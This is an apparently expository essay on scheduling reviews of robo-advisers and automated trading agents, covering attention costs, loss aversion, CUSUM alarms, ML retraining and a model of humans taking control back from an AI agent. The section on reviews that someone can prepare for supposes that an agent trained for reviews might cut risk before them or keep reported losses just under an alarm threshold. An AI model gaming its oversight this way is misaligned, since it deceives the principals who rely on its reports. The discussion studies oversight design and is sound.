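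Once the client accepts a proposal, the adviser knows a range in which her risk aversion, γ, must lie. When its view of the market changes, it can adjust the portfolio without contacting her by finding a new position that would score above her threshold for every value in that range. As the stock becomes more attractive, the set of safe positions shrinks, because positions are larger and a given error in γ matters more. If the set became empty, the adviser could no longer be sure of satisfying her, and it would be sensible to ask for new scores.

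### Many answers in one sitting

Averaging a client's answers removes errors that vary from one answer to the next, but not an error they all share. Suppose a client with β = 4 starts a session after a month in which the market returned ten percentage points less than expected. In Capponi and colleagues' model, she would overstate her risk aversion by 49% in every round that day. Averaging nine rounds would reduce the random error, but the adviser's estimate would still be about 49% too high.

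Letting the client choose the date makes this more likely. Capponi and colleagues expect that reviews prompted by market conditions would tend to follow extreme returns, when distortions are largest, and that the best interval between reviews would be longer than under a fixed schedule. An adviser could keep the scoring method and avoid much of the problem by spreading the rounds over several months, so that each answer follows different returns. It could also correct the scores for recent returns, as it could with a stated number.

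The adviser could also ask the client about lotteries rather than the current market. Chen and Liu (2024), in *A Robo-Advisor System*, ask which of two lotteries she prefers, such as a 1% chance of $500,000 or a 50% chance of $5,000. Their method keeps the questionnaire short by using earlier users' ratings of the lotteries to pick the pairs that reveal the most about a new user. It then finds all the utility functions consistent with her choices, without assuming a particular shape, and uses a pessimistic, an optimistic or a neutral one to build the portfolio.

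Chen and Liu designed the questionnaire for a new client to answer once, but an adviser could repeat the same pairs of lotteries every few months. The lotteries stay the same when the market moves, so a different answer would suggest that the client has changed, although a recent loss might influence her choices. The lotteries in their example set offer only prizes, so a client's answers may reveal little about how she would react to losing a third of her savings, which is when an adviser most needs to know her attitude to risk.

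## How often do people look at their investments, and does looking more often help?

The schedules calculated so far assume that the principal keeps to them. Investors who manage their own money choose when to look, and economists have studied that choice since the 1980s. Some of this research treats each look as a purchase of information and calculates how often it is worth the price. Other research, mostly by behavioural economists, examines how seeing gains and losses affects investors' decisions.

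### The price of a look

*Transactions Costs and Portfolio Choice in a Discrete-Continuous Time Setting* (Duffie and Sun, 1986) models an investor who sees her wealth only when she makes a transaction, and each transaction costs a fixed fraction of her portfolio. She can use everything she knows to choose when to transact next, but the best interval is always the same. As in the expert's problem, the proportional cost keeps her wealth from affecting the choice.

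Gabaix and Laibson's *The 6D Bias and the Equity-Premium Puzzle* works out how long an investor should wait between looks at her savings. She keeps them in a managed fund that rebalances itself to hold a constant share of stocks, and she pays her bills from a checking account. Every D years she looks at the fund and moves money between the two. Because the fund handles the rebalancing, her reason for looking is to find out how much she can afford to spend.

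Let w be the share of stocks, σ their volatility and γ her relative risk aversion. The variance of her wealth t years after a look is w²σ²t, which averages ½w²σ²D over the interval. Her spending fails to respond to these changes, and the resulting loss is γ/2 times the average variance, or ¼γw²σ²D as a share of wealth. If each look costs a share q of her wealth and she discounts the future at a rate ρ, all her future looks together cost about q/(ρD). The sum of the two is smallest at

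D = [2/(wσ)] × √[q/(γρ)].

This is a square-root rule, like the expert's rule under random drift. Gabaix and Laibson set q, the cost of a review, at 0.04% of wealth, which is 1% of a year's spending, or $40 for someone with $100,000. With stock volatility (σ) at 16%, risk aversion (γ) at 3, the share of wealth in stocks (w) at 78% and the discount rate (ρ) at 1%, the best interval is about two years. For someone with only 5% of her wealth in stocks, it is about 30 years. The result depends heavily on the discount rate, which is hard to observe. Raising it from 1% to 4% shortens the two-year interval to just under one year.

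Panageas, Abel and Eberly (2007), in *Optimal Inattention to the Stock Market*, also find that the investor should look at equally spaced dates. Their investor lives off a riskless account between looks, so a longer interval means keeping more money there. According to Kellogg Insight's *Don't Look Now* (2008), an article from Eberly's business school, the best interval is almost eight months if a look costs 0.01% of wealth, and more than two years if it costs 0.1%. The interval therefore becomes roughly three times as long when the cost is ten times as high, as it would if it grew with the square root of the cost.

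Cautious investors should look less often in these models too. In Gabaix and Laibson's formula, raising risk aversion (γ) from 3 to 6 halves the share of stocks and lengthens the interval between looks from 1.9 years to 2.6. In the Kellogg article, Eberly says this is because a safer portfolio grows more slowly, so it needs attention less often.

These intervals are too long for a machine whose market inputs become outdated. The investor in Gabaix and Laibson's model has already delegated her portfolio to a fund that needs no instructions, so by not looking she misses only the chance to adjust her spending. An expert's machine also loses money by holding the wrong position. The expert should review it about every seven weeks if a review costs 0.01% of wealth, risk tolerance is 0.5, and the stock's Sharpe ratio moves by about 0.2 a year, as assumed earlier for calendar time.

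### Looking without trading

Looking at a portfolio and trading are separate decisions if each has its own cost. *Optimal Inattention to the Stock Market With Information Costs and Transactions Costs* (Abel, Eberly and Panageas, 2013) models an investor who faces both a cost of looking and a cost of moving money between accounts. In general, what she sees when she looks determines both whether she trades and when she looks again.

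If the fixed part of the trading cost is small enough, however, she eventually looks at constant intervals and trades every time. A look is worth paying for only if she is likely to act on it, so she moves just enough money into her spending account to last until the next one. By then the account is empty, and she has to trade again. With a larger trading cost, she sometimes looks, sees that her position is close enough, and leaves it alone.

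Investors check their investments much more often than they trade. *Durable consumption and asset management with transaction and observation costs* (Alvarez, Guiso and Lippi, 2011) measures both habits using a 2003 survey of customers of the Italian bank Unicredit. That survey deliberately included many wealthy customers, so the paper compares it with a 2004 Bank of Italy survey that represents Italian households. The Bank of Italy survey had no question about how often people check, so the paper estimates that figure from the Unicredit answers.

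| Group | Median looks per year | Typical trades per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unicredit investors | 12 | 2 |
| Unicredit investors who own stocks directly | 12 | 4 |
| Italian households with financial investments | 3.6 (estimated) | 0.4 |

In a second Unicredit survey, from 2007, 72.5% of investors looked at their investments more often than they traded, 24% did both equally often, and 3.5% traded more often than they looked. Of the 126 investors in the 2003 survey who checked their investments every day, only 29 also traded every day, while 22 traded less than once a year, only when an investment matured, or never.

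Alvarez, Guiso and Lippi explain the gap with a model in which a household saves to buy durable goods such as cars and furniture. The household faces one cost for checking its wealth and another for changing its portfolio or its stock of goods. If a check shows that the ratio of financial wealth to goods is within a certain range, the household changes nothing, but it checks again sooner when the ratio is closer to the edge of that range.

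The model matches the behaviour of the more active investors with a looking cost of only 5 cents on $100,000. The same looking cost fits the typical household if changing the stock of goods costs about 1% of its value. The household then looks 4.5 times a year and trades 0.4 times a year. The trading cost reduces its welfare by as much as a 3.5% cut in consumption would, and the looking cost adds about 0.01 of a percentage point. At these costs, looking between 4 and 12 times a year is almost as good as watching continuously.

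The 5-cent figure is uncertain, since the estimate in a 2010 version of the same paper was about one basis point (0.01% of wealth), 200 times as high. But the eight-month result also implies a very low cost. By the square-root rule, an investor who looks every month instead of every eight months behaves as though a look cost 1/64 of a basis point, or about 16 cents on $100,000. Few people value the time it takes to study a portfolio at so little. Many of these looks are probably quick glances at a balance, prompted by curiosity or worry.

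A principal's review takes more work than a glance, so its cost should not be set at 5 or 16 cents. The surveys do suggest that people will evaluate a machine far more often than they change its inputs, a pattern that Liang, Strub and Wang's model does not allow.

### Information that ages

The costly-attention models above assume that the investor knows how the market behaves and is unsure only of her own wealth. In *When and what to learn in a changing world* (Barilla, 2025), market conditions switch at random between good and bad, and the investor has to act at every moment without seeing which they are. She can buy information at any time, for a fixed cost plus a cost that rises with how much she learns.

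Barilla proves that an investor eventually either stops buying information or buys it at regular intervals. If she keeps buying, each update leaves her fairly confident that one of two states holds, and she then waits a fixed time that depends on that state. An investor who starts with too little information may never find it worthwhile to buy any, even though she would keep buying it if she had started with more. In Barilla's portfolio example, such an investor permanently holds only the safe asset. A principal should therefore not decide whether periodic reviews are worthwhile based on what she knows before the first thorough one.

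In this model, greater volatility makes information go out of date sooner, which is a reason to buy it more often, but also reduces the value of each purchase. Updates can therefore become more or less frequent as volatility rises. The earlier result was that an expert should never review if p hardly moves. Reviewing may also not be worthwhile if conditions change too fast.

Barilla's investor also handles old information differently from the machine in the expert's problem. Between updates, her confidence drifts back towards the long-run average:

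p_t = e^(−λt) p_0 + (1 − e^(−λt)) π,

where p_0 is her belief at the last update, π is the share of time that conditions are good in the long run, and λ is the total rate at which they switch. If she was 90% sure that conditions were good, π is 50% and λ is 0.5 a year, she is 74% sure after one year. She moves towards a more diversified portfolio as her confidence fades. The expert's machine keeps betting on its last figure at full strength. A designer could program it to fade old inputs in the same way, which would reduce the losses from a late review if conditions do tend to return to an average.

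*Portfolio selection with costly information acquisition* (Liang, Wang and Xia, 2025) models an investor who chooses at every moment how much to spend on research into a stock's expected return. If her beliefs are normally distributed, the best amount of research depends only on how uncertain she still is, and she can plan it all at the start. Later gains and losses do not change the plan. The model assumes that the expected return is constant, so the result applies to learning a fixed value, not to tracking one that changes. It still gives an expert some reason not to do extra research merely because the trading agent has had a bad month.

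### When an update makes things worse

More information cannot hurt an investor on average if she uses it well, because she could always ignore it. But an update can easily make a particular decision worse. *Ex Ante and Scenario-Conditional Value of Information in Dynamic Portfolio Choice* (Pohlschmidt and Zhu, 2026) compares an investor who keeps her initial belief about a stock's expected return with one who revises it as prices move. Revising corrects a wrong initial position, but it also makes the position fluctuate, because price movements are mostly noise.

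Over a short enough horizon, an investor who revises their estimate of a stock's return does worse than one who ignores new prices if the square of the error in the initial estimate is less than half the variance of the belief. Suppose both investors believe that the stock will return 6% a year, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The threshold is then an error of 2.8 points, so the investor who ignores new prices does better if the true return is between 3.2% and 8.8%. Under a normal distribution, the chance of this is about 52%. Revising is still worthwhile on average, because large errors are so expensive.

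An expert who judged each review by its result could therefore conclude, wrongly, that most of her reviews were a waste. She could also reduce the damage from noise by not acting on every new estimate. Cohen, Henckel and colleagues (2018), in *Switching Cost Models as Hypothesis Tests*, study someone who pays a cost each time she changes the figure she uses. She should keep the old figure until the new estimate lies outside a band around it, and the band works like a confidence interval. For a constant quantity, its half-width is approximately

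(2k/Γ)^(1/4) standard errors,

where k is the cost of a change and Γ measures the penalty for using a wrong figure. Because of the fourth root, the cost has to rise sixteenfold to double the width of the band. An expert who has seen 60 rises in 100 periods has a standard error of about five percentage points. With a half-width of one standard error, she would leave the machine at 0.6 unless the new estimate fell below about 0.55 or rose above about 0.65.

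### Myopic loss aversion

These investors all treat what they see only as information. Real investors also react to it emotionally, which could make frequent looking harmful even when it is free.

*Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, by Benartzi and Thaler, tries to explain why stocks have earned much more than bonds over the last century. Standard models can explain the gap only if investors are implausibly averse to risk. Benartzi and Thaler propose that investors judge their portfolios often and are loss averse, meaning that a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. Such investors would find stocks and bonds about equally attractive if they evaluated their returns roughly once a year.

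Gabaix and Laibson attribute the same puzzle to people looking too rarely. If households adjust their spending only once a year, their spending hardly responds to the market within a quarter, so stocks appear safer in the data than they are. An economist using quarterly figures would then overestimate risk aversion by a factor of 24. The two explanations are compatible, because someone can check her returns every year but take much longer to change her spending.

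Suppose a stock fund has an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%. Over a fraction t of a year, the expected return is 8% × t, but the typical fluctuation is 20% × √t. Over short periods the fluctuation is much larger than the expected return, so someone who looks often will see losses almost as frequently as gains. The table assumes normally distributed returns and no compounding. Its last column shows the average value of a look to someone for whom losses count twice as much as gains.

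| Time between looks | Chance that a look shows a loss | Looks per year that show a loss | Average gain minus twice the average loss, per look |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trading day | 49% | 122 | −0.5% |
| One month | 45% | 5.4 | −1.3% |
| Three months | 42% | 1.7 | −1.1% |
| Six months | 39% | 0.8 | +0.1% |
| One year | 34% | 0.3 | +3.4% |

The fund seems worse to her than cash that earns nothing if she looks every month, but attractive if she looks once a year. The fund and her attitude to a given gain or loss are the same in both cases.

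Gneezy and Potters tested this idea in 1997 with a simple bet. A player loses her stake with probability 2/3 and otherwise wins 2.5 times the stake. For someone who feels a loss 1.4 times as strongly as a gain, a single bet is unattractive, because 2.5 × 1/3 is less than 1.4 × 2/3. Three bets viewed together are attractive to her, because she ends up behind only if she loses all three, which happens 30% of the time. Players who saw their results three bets at a time did stake more than players who saw each result separately. Someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains would find the bet unattractive either way, so by this calculation grouping the results would change decisions only for people with mild loss aversion.

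Other experiments were closer to real investing. Thaler, Tversky, Kahneman and Schwartz (1997) had students divide money between two funds and found that those who saw returns less often took more risk. Haigh and List (2005) repeated the betting experiment with professional traders, who reacted to the frequency of feedback even more strongly than students did. Larson, List and Metcalfe later ran a field experiment in which professional traders who received prices less often held more of the risky assets and earned more. Professional experience does not seem to prevent this effect.

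Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2017), however, found that less frequent reports of returns did not increase investment in stocks in a more realistic setting. The effect found in betting experiments was not robust to a different distribution of returns or to a delay of several days between a choice and its result. Clients of robo-advisers normally wait much longer than that, so the betting experiments may exaggerate how much the frequency of reports affects them.

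The betting experiments also changed two things at once. Players who saw their results less often had to fix their stakes for three rounds at a time, so they had less feedback and less freedom to act on it. A robo-adviser can limit one without the other. Revolut's limit of one portfolio switch a month, for example, does not stop customers from checking their balances every day. Players in the experiments also knew the odds, so they learned nothing useful about the next bet from seeing a result, and the experiments can therefore measure the harm from looking often but not the benefit of fresh information.

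### The urge to act, and the urge to look away

In a model by Pagel, news about wealth affects the investor directly, and bad news has a stronger effect than good news, so looking hurts on average. If the average pain of a look is proportional to the typical fluctuation since the last one, then n looks in a year hurt √n times as much in total as one look. Looking monthly would be about 3.5 times as painful as looking yearly, and looking on each of 250 trading days about 16 times.

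Pagel's investor also makes large changes to her portfolio when she looks, to bring good news forward or put bad news off. She would like to commit to looking less often than she does, because this would stop her from spending too much. A robo-adviser that fixes review dates in advance could provide this commitment. It would also manage the portfolio between reviews, so she would lose less by not looking than an investor who has to trade for herself.

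Barilla cites several studies, including Karlsson and colleagues (2009) and Sicherman and colleagues (2016), that document an "ostrich effect", in which investors monitor their portfolios more after good news than after bad. Emotion need not be the only cause, because in Barilla's model an investor who buys information optimally can also respond differently to good and bad news in some cases where the assets differ.

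This habit would be worse than random mistakes for a client who restates her attitude to risk. Suppose she reports only after months in which the market beat expectations. With a volatility of 20% a year, the average surprise in those months is about 4.6 percentage points. If her distortion parameter β is 4, a surprise of that size leads her to understate her risk aversion by about 17%. Averaging her reports would not remove this error, because they all err in the same direction. The machine would also receive no new instructions during a long decline, when her circumstances might well have changed. Capponi and colleagues expect extreme returns to prompt reviews, but she would respond only to the good ones.

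### Weighing fresh inputs against worse instructions

Looking often could still be worthwhile if updated market figures gain a client more than her distorted instructions cost her. For example, suppose a client has $100,000 and should hold 60% of it in stocks, in the market that Capponi and colleagues use. If the machine can update its market figures only at her reviews, and the stock's Sharpe ratio again moves by about 0.2 a year, stale figures cost her about $240 a year with annual reviews and about $20 with monthly ones. Monthly reviews therefore save her about $220 a year compared with annual reviews, before any review cost.

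If seeing monthly losses leads her to cut her stocks from 60% to 40%, she loses about $330 a year, and the extra reviews have made her worse off. A cut of about 16 percentage points would cancel the benefit of the extra reviews. If the machine updates its own market figures, as the adviser in Capponi and colleagues does, monthly reviews help less, and a smaller cut cancels the benefit.

The reduction may not be a mistake. The calculation assumes that 60% is right for her however often she looks. But if monthly losses make her unhappy and she will see them anyway, a smaller holding may suit her. An adviser could help her more by changing what she sees than by overruling her choice.

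The expert's case is different because she supplies a probability. The experiments show that professionals take less risk when they see results more often, but not whether frequent losses make their probability estimates too pessimistic. If they do, the error would matter a great deal for the bold expert with θ = 5, because a 1% change in p shifts her position by more than a tenth of her wealth.

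Some evidence from investors who trade for themselves also supports paying attention. Liang, Wang and Xia cite studies, including Gargano and Rossi (2018), which suggest that an investor's capacity to process information can substantially affect her trading performance. Skilled investors may pay more attention, though, so this does not show that an average client would gain by looking more. A self-directed investor also has to look in order to trade, whereas an automated agent trades without her.

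Either principal can often get new inputs without looking at her results again. An expert can re-estimate p from market data before she checks the machine's profits and losses. A robo-adviser can ask a client about her job, family and plans before showing her the latest return, and it can show that return over a year instead of a month.

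## Should reviews follow the calendar or an alarm?

The schedules calculated for the expert assume that each review reveals p, the true probability of a rise. An expert who has only past returns to study would need far more of them to estimate p than arrive between two reviews.

Suppose the machine uses 0.60 and the true p has fallen to 0.55. An estimate based on n periods has a standard error, or typical random error, of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.60, the standard error after 20 periods is 11 percentage points, more than twice the gap of 0.05. The gap equals two standard errors when n = 0.24/0.025² = 384. Even then, she would miss the change about half the time, because her estimate is as likely to land above 0.55 as below it. She needs about 780 periods for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

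A trading strategy's profits are just as hard to judge. A strategy that earns 5% a year above cash with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. After T years, the standard error of its average return is 10%/√T, so the expected result is 0.5 × √T standard errors above zero, and it takes 16 years to reach two standard errors. Recording results daily instead of yearly does not help, because the average return depends only on where the account started and finished. The wait is the same in the binomial market. If rises and falls are the same size, a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5 means that the price rises on about 51.6% of days, and distinguishing that from 50% takes 4,000 trading days, or 16 years.

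A review can do what the schedule models assume only if the expert has information from outside the price record, such as a change in regulation or a fault in the machine's data. Volatility is an exception because it can be estimated quickly from prices alone. An estimate from n daily returns has a relative error of about 1/√(2n), or 16% after 20 days, so a doubling of volatility can be detected within a month.

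### How an alarm works

An expert who tests the record on fixed dates decides in advance how much data to collect. A sequential test updates its result after every period and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The best-known sequential test for a change is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Basseville and Nikiforov's textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* (1993) derives it in several ways, all of which lead to the same steps:

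1. Choose the normal probability of a rise, p₀, and the probability that should set off an alarm, p₁.
2. After each period, calculate a score s, the logarithm of the outcome's probability under p₁ divided by its probability under p₀.
3. Add the score to a running total g, and set the total to zero if it becomes negative: g_k = max(0, g_(k−1) + s_k).
4. Raise the alarm when g reaches a threshold h.

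While p is normal, the average score is below zero and the total keeps returning to zero, but after the change the average score is above zero and the total climbs. Without the reset in step 3, a long good record would build up a large negative total, and a later decline would go unnoticed at least until it had cancelled that total.

With p₀ = 0.6 and p₁ = 0.5, the level at which the example stock is no longer worth holding, a fall adds ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 to the total and a rise subtracts 0.182. If the stock falls, rises twice, falls three times, rises and falls again, the totals after each period are 0.22, 0.04, 0, 0.22, 0.45, 0.67, 0.49 and 0.71. With a threshold of 3, even an unbroken run of falls starting from zero would take 14 periods to set off the alarm.

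The table shows approximate averages for three thresholds, calculated with a standard formula for random walks.

| Threshold h | Periods until a false alarm, if p stays at 0.6 | Periods until the alarm, after p falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 65 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 110 |
| 4 | 3,100 | 160 |

Raising the threshold by 1 cuts false alarms to about a third and adds roughly 50 periods of delay. Smaller falls take longer to detect. If the expert wants to catch a fall to 0.55 and accepts a false alarm every 1,000 periods, the average delay is about 240 periods.

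No method detects the specified change faster than a CUSUM alarm with the same rate of false alarms, if the delay is measured in the worst case. But the gain over a plain test at fixed dates is modest. An expert who checks the record every 96 periods, and acts if the share of rises is at least two standard errors below 0.6, has a false alarm about every 4,200 periods. She detects a fall to 0.5 after roughly 200 periods on average, compared with about 170 for a CUSUM alarm with the same rate of false alarms.

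A period in this example is roughly a year, so any of these delays would be longer than the expert's career. A daily strategy has more periods, but each one provides much weaker evidence.

### Alarms for fund managers

Investors who hire fund managers have the same problem as a principal with a trading agent. Yashchin, Philips and Stein brought the factory method to investment in *Monitoring Active Portfolios Using Statistical Process Control* (1997). The practice started at IBM's pension fund, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Three Approaches to Finding Active Manager Skill* (2021).

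*Using Statistical Process Control to Monitor Active Managers* (2003), by the same three researchers, gives the best-known version. It measures a manager by the information ratio, which is like the Sharpe ratio but compares returns with a benchmark instead of cash. The alarm is designed to detect a drop from 0.5, an exceptional record, to zero. With a threshold that gives a false alarm every 84 months on average, it detects the drop after 41 months. The formula behind the table above reproduces these figures. By the same formula, an investor who wanted a false alarm only once in 20 years would have to accept a delay of nearly seven years.

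Forty-one months is much shorter than 16 years, but it is still a long wait. Take the expert with a risk tolerance of 0.5, whose review cost of 0.2% led to an interval of seven or eight months. If her strategy's Sharpe ratio drops from 0.5 to zero and the machine keeps trading as before, she loses the equivalent of about 6% of her wealth a year. Waiting for the alarm would cost her about a fifth of her wealth. If scheduled reviews show whether the strategy still works, she finds the drop after about four months on average and loses about 2%. But if she only studies the same returns the alarm uses, she won't find the drop any sooner than she would by waiting for the alarm.

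An alarm also doesn't show what to do next. Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) tested this on funds investing in US and global shares between 1993 and 2020. It selected managers with above-median records over three years, waited for a CUSUM alarm, and followed them for three more years. An investor who dropped every manager at the alarm would have been right 52.8% of the time, barely better than chance.

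The firm instead uses the alarm to start an investigation. An analyst checks whether the manager did better than close peers with the same investment style, whether those peers beat their benchmark over the long run, and whether the whole peer group was doing badly at the time. Of the managers who passed all three checks, 62.1% recovered. Keeping these managers and dropping the rest was right 59.5% of the time. The gain is small and comes from the firm's test of its own method, but it supports treating an alarm as a reason for a review and leaving the decision to the reviewer.

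### Retraining by date and by alarm

Few studies compare calendar and triggered reviews of trading agents directly, but two experiments on retraining machine learning models make the same comparison.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* compared several rules on seven datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays and photographs of wild animals. Three statistical alarms triggered retraining when they detected a change in the data or in the model's errors. Another rule retrained at a fixed frequency, chosen from past data. The paper's own method fits a simple regression to the past errors of earlier models, using each model's age and measures of how far the data have shifted. It uses this regression to predict the range of total future costs with and without retraining now, and retrains if the 95th percentile is lower with retraining.

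Each rule's score combined errors and retraining costs, over a range of prices for retraining. The cost forecast beat every alarm and the fixed frequency on all seven datasets. The fixed frequency beat all three alarms only on the flight-delay dataset. At the usual 5% significance level, it lost to an alarm called ADWIN on six datasets but beat each of the other two alarms on five.

The electricity results show why it helped to forecast costs. The table gives averages for a low retraining cost and for one nine times as high. Lower total costs are better.

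| Rule | Retrainings, cheap | Total cost, cheap | Retrainings, expensive | Total cost, expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed frequency | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| ADWIN alarm | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Cost forecast | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

The alarm tests whether the data have changed, regardless of what retraining costs, but a principal needs to know whether the change is large enough to justify the cost of a review. The expert already makes that comparison when she chooses her interval, because she waits as long as the next period's loss is below the average cost so far. She could apply the same rule to fresh forecasts of her losses instead of fixing the interval in advance.

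Fixed schedules did much better in a larger experiment, reported in *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026). The experiment consists of 3,933 simulated runs in which a simple classifier labels a stream of data whose underlying pattern changes. Each artificial stream has 10,000 items, and the pattern starts to change halfway through. The change is abrupt, gradual or recurring, where recurring means that the pattern switches back and forth every 1,000 items. Each rule for when to retrain is limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and a retrained model comes into use only after a delay.

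Dasari compared retraining at equal intervals with retraining when an alarm goes off, using two alarms. One goes off when the error rate over the last 200 items exceeds a threshold. The other, ADWIN, goes off when there is a statistically clear difference between older and newer errors. The table shows accuracy on the artificial data after the change, for models that learn nothing between retrainings.

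| Rule | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Equal intervals did clearly better than alarms when the change was abrupt or gradual. Alarms did better when changes recurred, but by too little to rule out chance. Equal intervals also did better on average on two real datasets, covering network attacks and loan defaults, though each had only three versions of the stream.

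The error threshold failed because of false alarms. In runs with short delays, it used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the abrupt change and none afterwards, when they would have helped. The problem looks more like a badly set threshold than a flaw in alarms generally. The normal error rate was 23.8% and the threshold was 27%. Over 200 items, chance alone moves the error rate by about three percentage points, so the threshold was only about one standard error above normal.

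After an abrupt change, longer delays improved this alarm's accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7%. The simulator blocked new retrainings until the last one was finished, which limited false alarms and left some of the budget for later. A designer could get the same benefit by requiring a minimum gap between alarms. Delays can also disrupt a fixed schedule. When retraining took 520 steps and the schedule called for it every 500, the simulator skipped every other retraining. An expert who needs six weeks to study the market can't keep to a monthly schedule either.

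ADWIN had the opposite fault. It used only 30% of its retraining budget, because a gradual change rarely produced a sharp enough contrast between old and new errors to set off the alarm. The experiment gives no credit for unused retrainings, which is much of the reason its results differ from those of *When to retrain a machine learning model*. That paper charges for every retraining, so an alarm that doesn't go off at least saves money. A principal who pays for each review is closer to that paper's setup, while a supervisor with a fixed number of review days a year is closer to Dasari's experiment.

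When the model also learned a little from every item, none of the 54 comparisons between rules showed a difference of practical importance, including those with never retraining. The trading equivalent is a program that re-estimates p by itself after every period.

These experiments probably overstate how well alarms work. The models received the correct label immediately after each prediction, and after the change an untrained model's accuracy fell from about 76% to little better than chance. A fall in p from 0.60 to 0.55 is much harder to detect.

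### Taking over from an AI whose errors cluster

After a review, the human can take over trading instead of letting the agent continue. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model a supervisor who can take over a project from an AI agent and later hand it back. Their example is a coding agent, but someone supervising a trading agent faces a similar decision.

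Yan and colleagues assume in their model that errors come in clusters. For example, an agent that misreads a file may act on the mistake and be misled again by the results. They represent this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. With their baseline numbers, an incident under AI control directly causes 0.5 further incidents on average. Including the incidents that these cause in turn, each spontaneous error eventually leads to about one more. Half of an incident's direct effect occurs within 1.5 units of time, in a project that lasts eight.

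At any moment, the supervisor knows the project's quality so far, who is in control, and when past incidents happened. While in control, the human chooses how hard to work and how carefully to check the AI's contributions. Checking weakens the link from one incident to the next. Human control has a base cost of 3.25 per unit of time, compared with 1.5 for the AI, and full checking adds 1.25. Each handover costs 0.20, and instability in the project's quality adds a further penalty.

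The supervisor also chooses how urgently to seek a handover. The urgency ν is a rate, so a handover takes 1/ν units of time on average, and being in a hurry costs 0.15ν² per unit of time. The best choice is

ν = (value under the other controller − value under the present one − 0.20) / 0.30,

kept between 0 and 4. If a change of control would gain less than the handover fee, the supervisor leaves things as they are. A gain of 0.50 gives a rate of 1 and an average wait of one unit of time, and a gain of 0.80 halves the wait. The gain from taking over is larger just after a cluster of incidents and shrinks as their effect fades. The smooth increase in urgency comes from the assumed cost of hurrying. Without that cost, the best rule would be a simple trigger, with the supervisor seeking a handover as fast as possible once the gain exceeded the fee.

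Yan and colleagues trained a program to approximate the best rule in simulations. When the AI started in control, the program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the human started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for permanent human control. A version without a detailed memory of when incidents happened scored −97.2 from the human start, which was worse than not switching.

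The share of time under human control depended strongly on how much errors clustered. When the AI started in control, the human's share was 0.9% if incidents had half the baseline effect on later ones, 46% at the baseline, and 74% at one and a half times the baseline. Costs mattered about as much. Raising the basic cost of human control from 25% below the baseline to 25% above it reduced the human's share from 76% to 14%.

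The evidence that real errors cluster comes from records of AI agents at work. In one set of coding sessions, a model that used past incidents predicted later ones better than a model that didn't, but the test covered only 52 incidents. In the simulation, the benefits of checking and switching are assumed, the supervisor sees every incident immediately, and the AI never changes its behaviour in response to supervision.

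For a trading agent, the closest match to these incidents would be visible mistakes, such as ordering the wrong share or misreading a price. Losing days don't count, because even a sound strategy has many. A supervisor can respond to a visible mistake within minutes, but evidence about the strategy's returns takes years to build up.

### Reviews that arrive at the wrong moment

Capponi and colleagues point out that if market moves trigger reviews, a robo-adviser will consult its client after extreme returns, when her reports are most distorted. We can estimate the size of the effect with their model. Suppose the adviser contacts her whenever the market's monthly return is at least ten percentage points above or below expectations. With a volatility of 20% a year, this happens about once a year on average, but at uneven intervals. If it happens soon after the last review, there are few ordinary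 months to dilute the extreme one. A client with β = 4 would typically misstate her risk aversion by about 20%, compared with 7% if she reported on the same date every year. If she reacts only to the latest month, a month bad enough to set off the alarm would lead her to overstate her risk aversion by more than 60% on average.

The problem comes from asking the client about her attitude to risk at that moment, and triggers can be used without doing so. Capponi and colleagues note that robo-advisers generally rebalance a portfolio when its weights have moved far enough from their targets. The program does this without consulting the client, so her mood can't affect the result.

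### Reviews that someone can prepare for

A trading agent's vendor can anticipate reviews that follow a calendar or a published alarm threshold. The vendor can reduce risk shortly before a scheduled review or keep reported losses just below the threshold. An agent trained to do well at reviews might learn to do the same.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies when a principal should inspect an agent who can respond in this way. The agent is a firm whose quality changes at random times, and its effort determines whether quality improves or worsens. The firm benefits from a good reputation. The principal pays for each inspection, which reveals the firm's current quality.

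If the principal mainly wants information, the best policy is to inspect at regular intervals. If it mainly wants the firm to work hard, the best policy is to inspect at random, with an inspection equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one was. Under regular inspections, the firm has the least reason to work hard just after one, because the next is far away and today's work may no longer matter by then. The principal has to inspect often enough to motivate the firm even at that point, so the firm has more incentive than necessary for the rest of the interval. Random inspections keep the incentive constant.

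Random inspections can be less frequent than regular ones and still keep a vendor careful. Suppose a vendor discounts the value of careful work at a continuous rate of 100% a year until the next inspection, so that work done a year ahead is worth only 37% as much to it as work done just before. Suppose also that the vendor takes care only if it expects at least half the value to remain. Regular inspections must then take place every 8.3 months, but random ones only every 12 months on average.

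Random review dates are wasteful for an expert who reviews an honest machine. Completely random reviews double the average age of the machine's inputs compared with equally frequent reviews at regular intervals. If p drifts at random, her total cost is about 41% higher even when she chooses the best average frequency. The case for surprise reviews therefore depends on whether the vendor or the agent can change its behaviour before a review, which Liang and colleagues' model of the expert leaves out.

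### A maximum interval with alarms

A principal can set a maximum gap between reviews and let alarms trigger some reviews earlier. Dasari suggests testing this combination in future work, with a minimum number of scheduled retrainings and extra ones after alarms. The results so far still give some guidance on how to design such a schedule.

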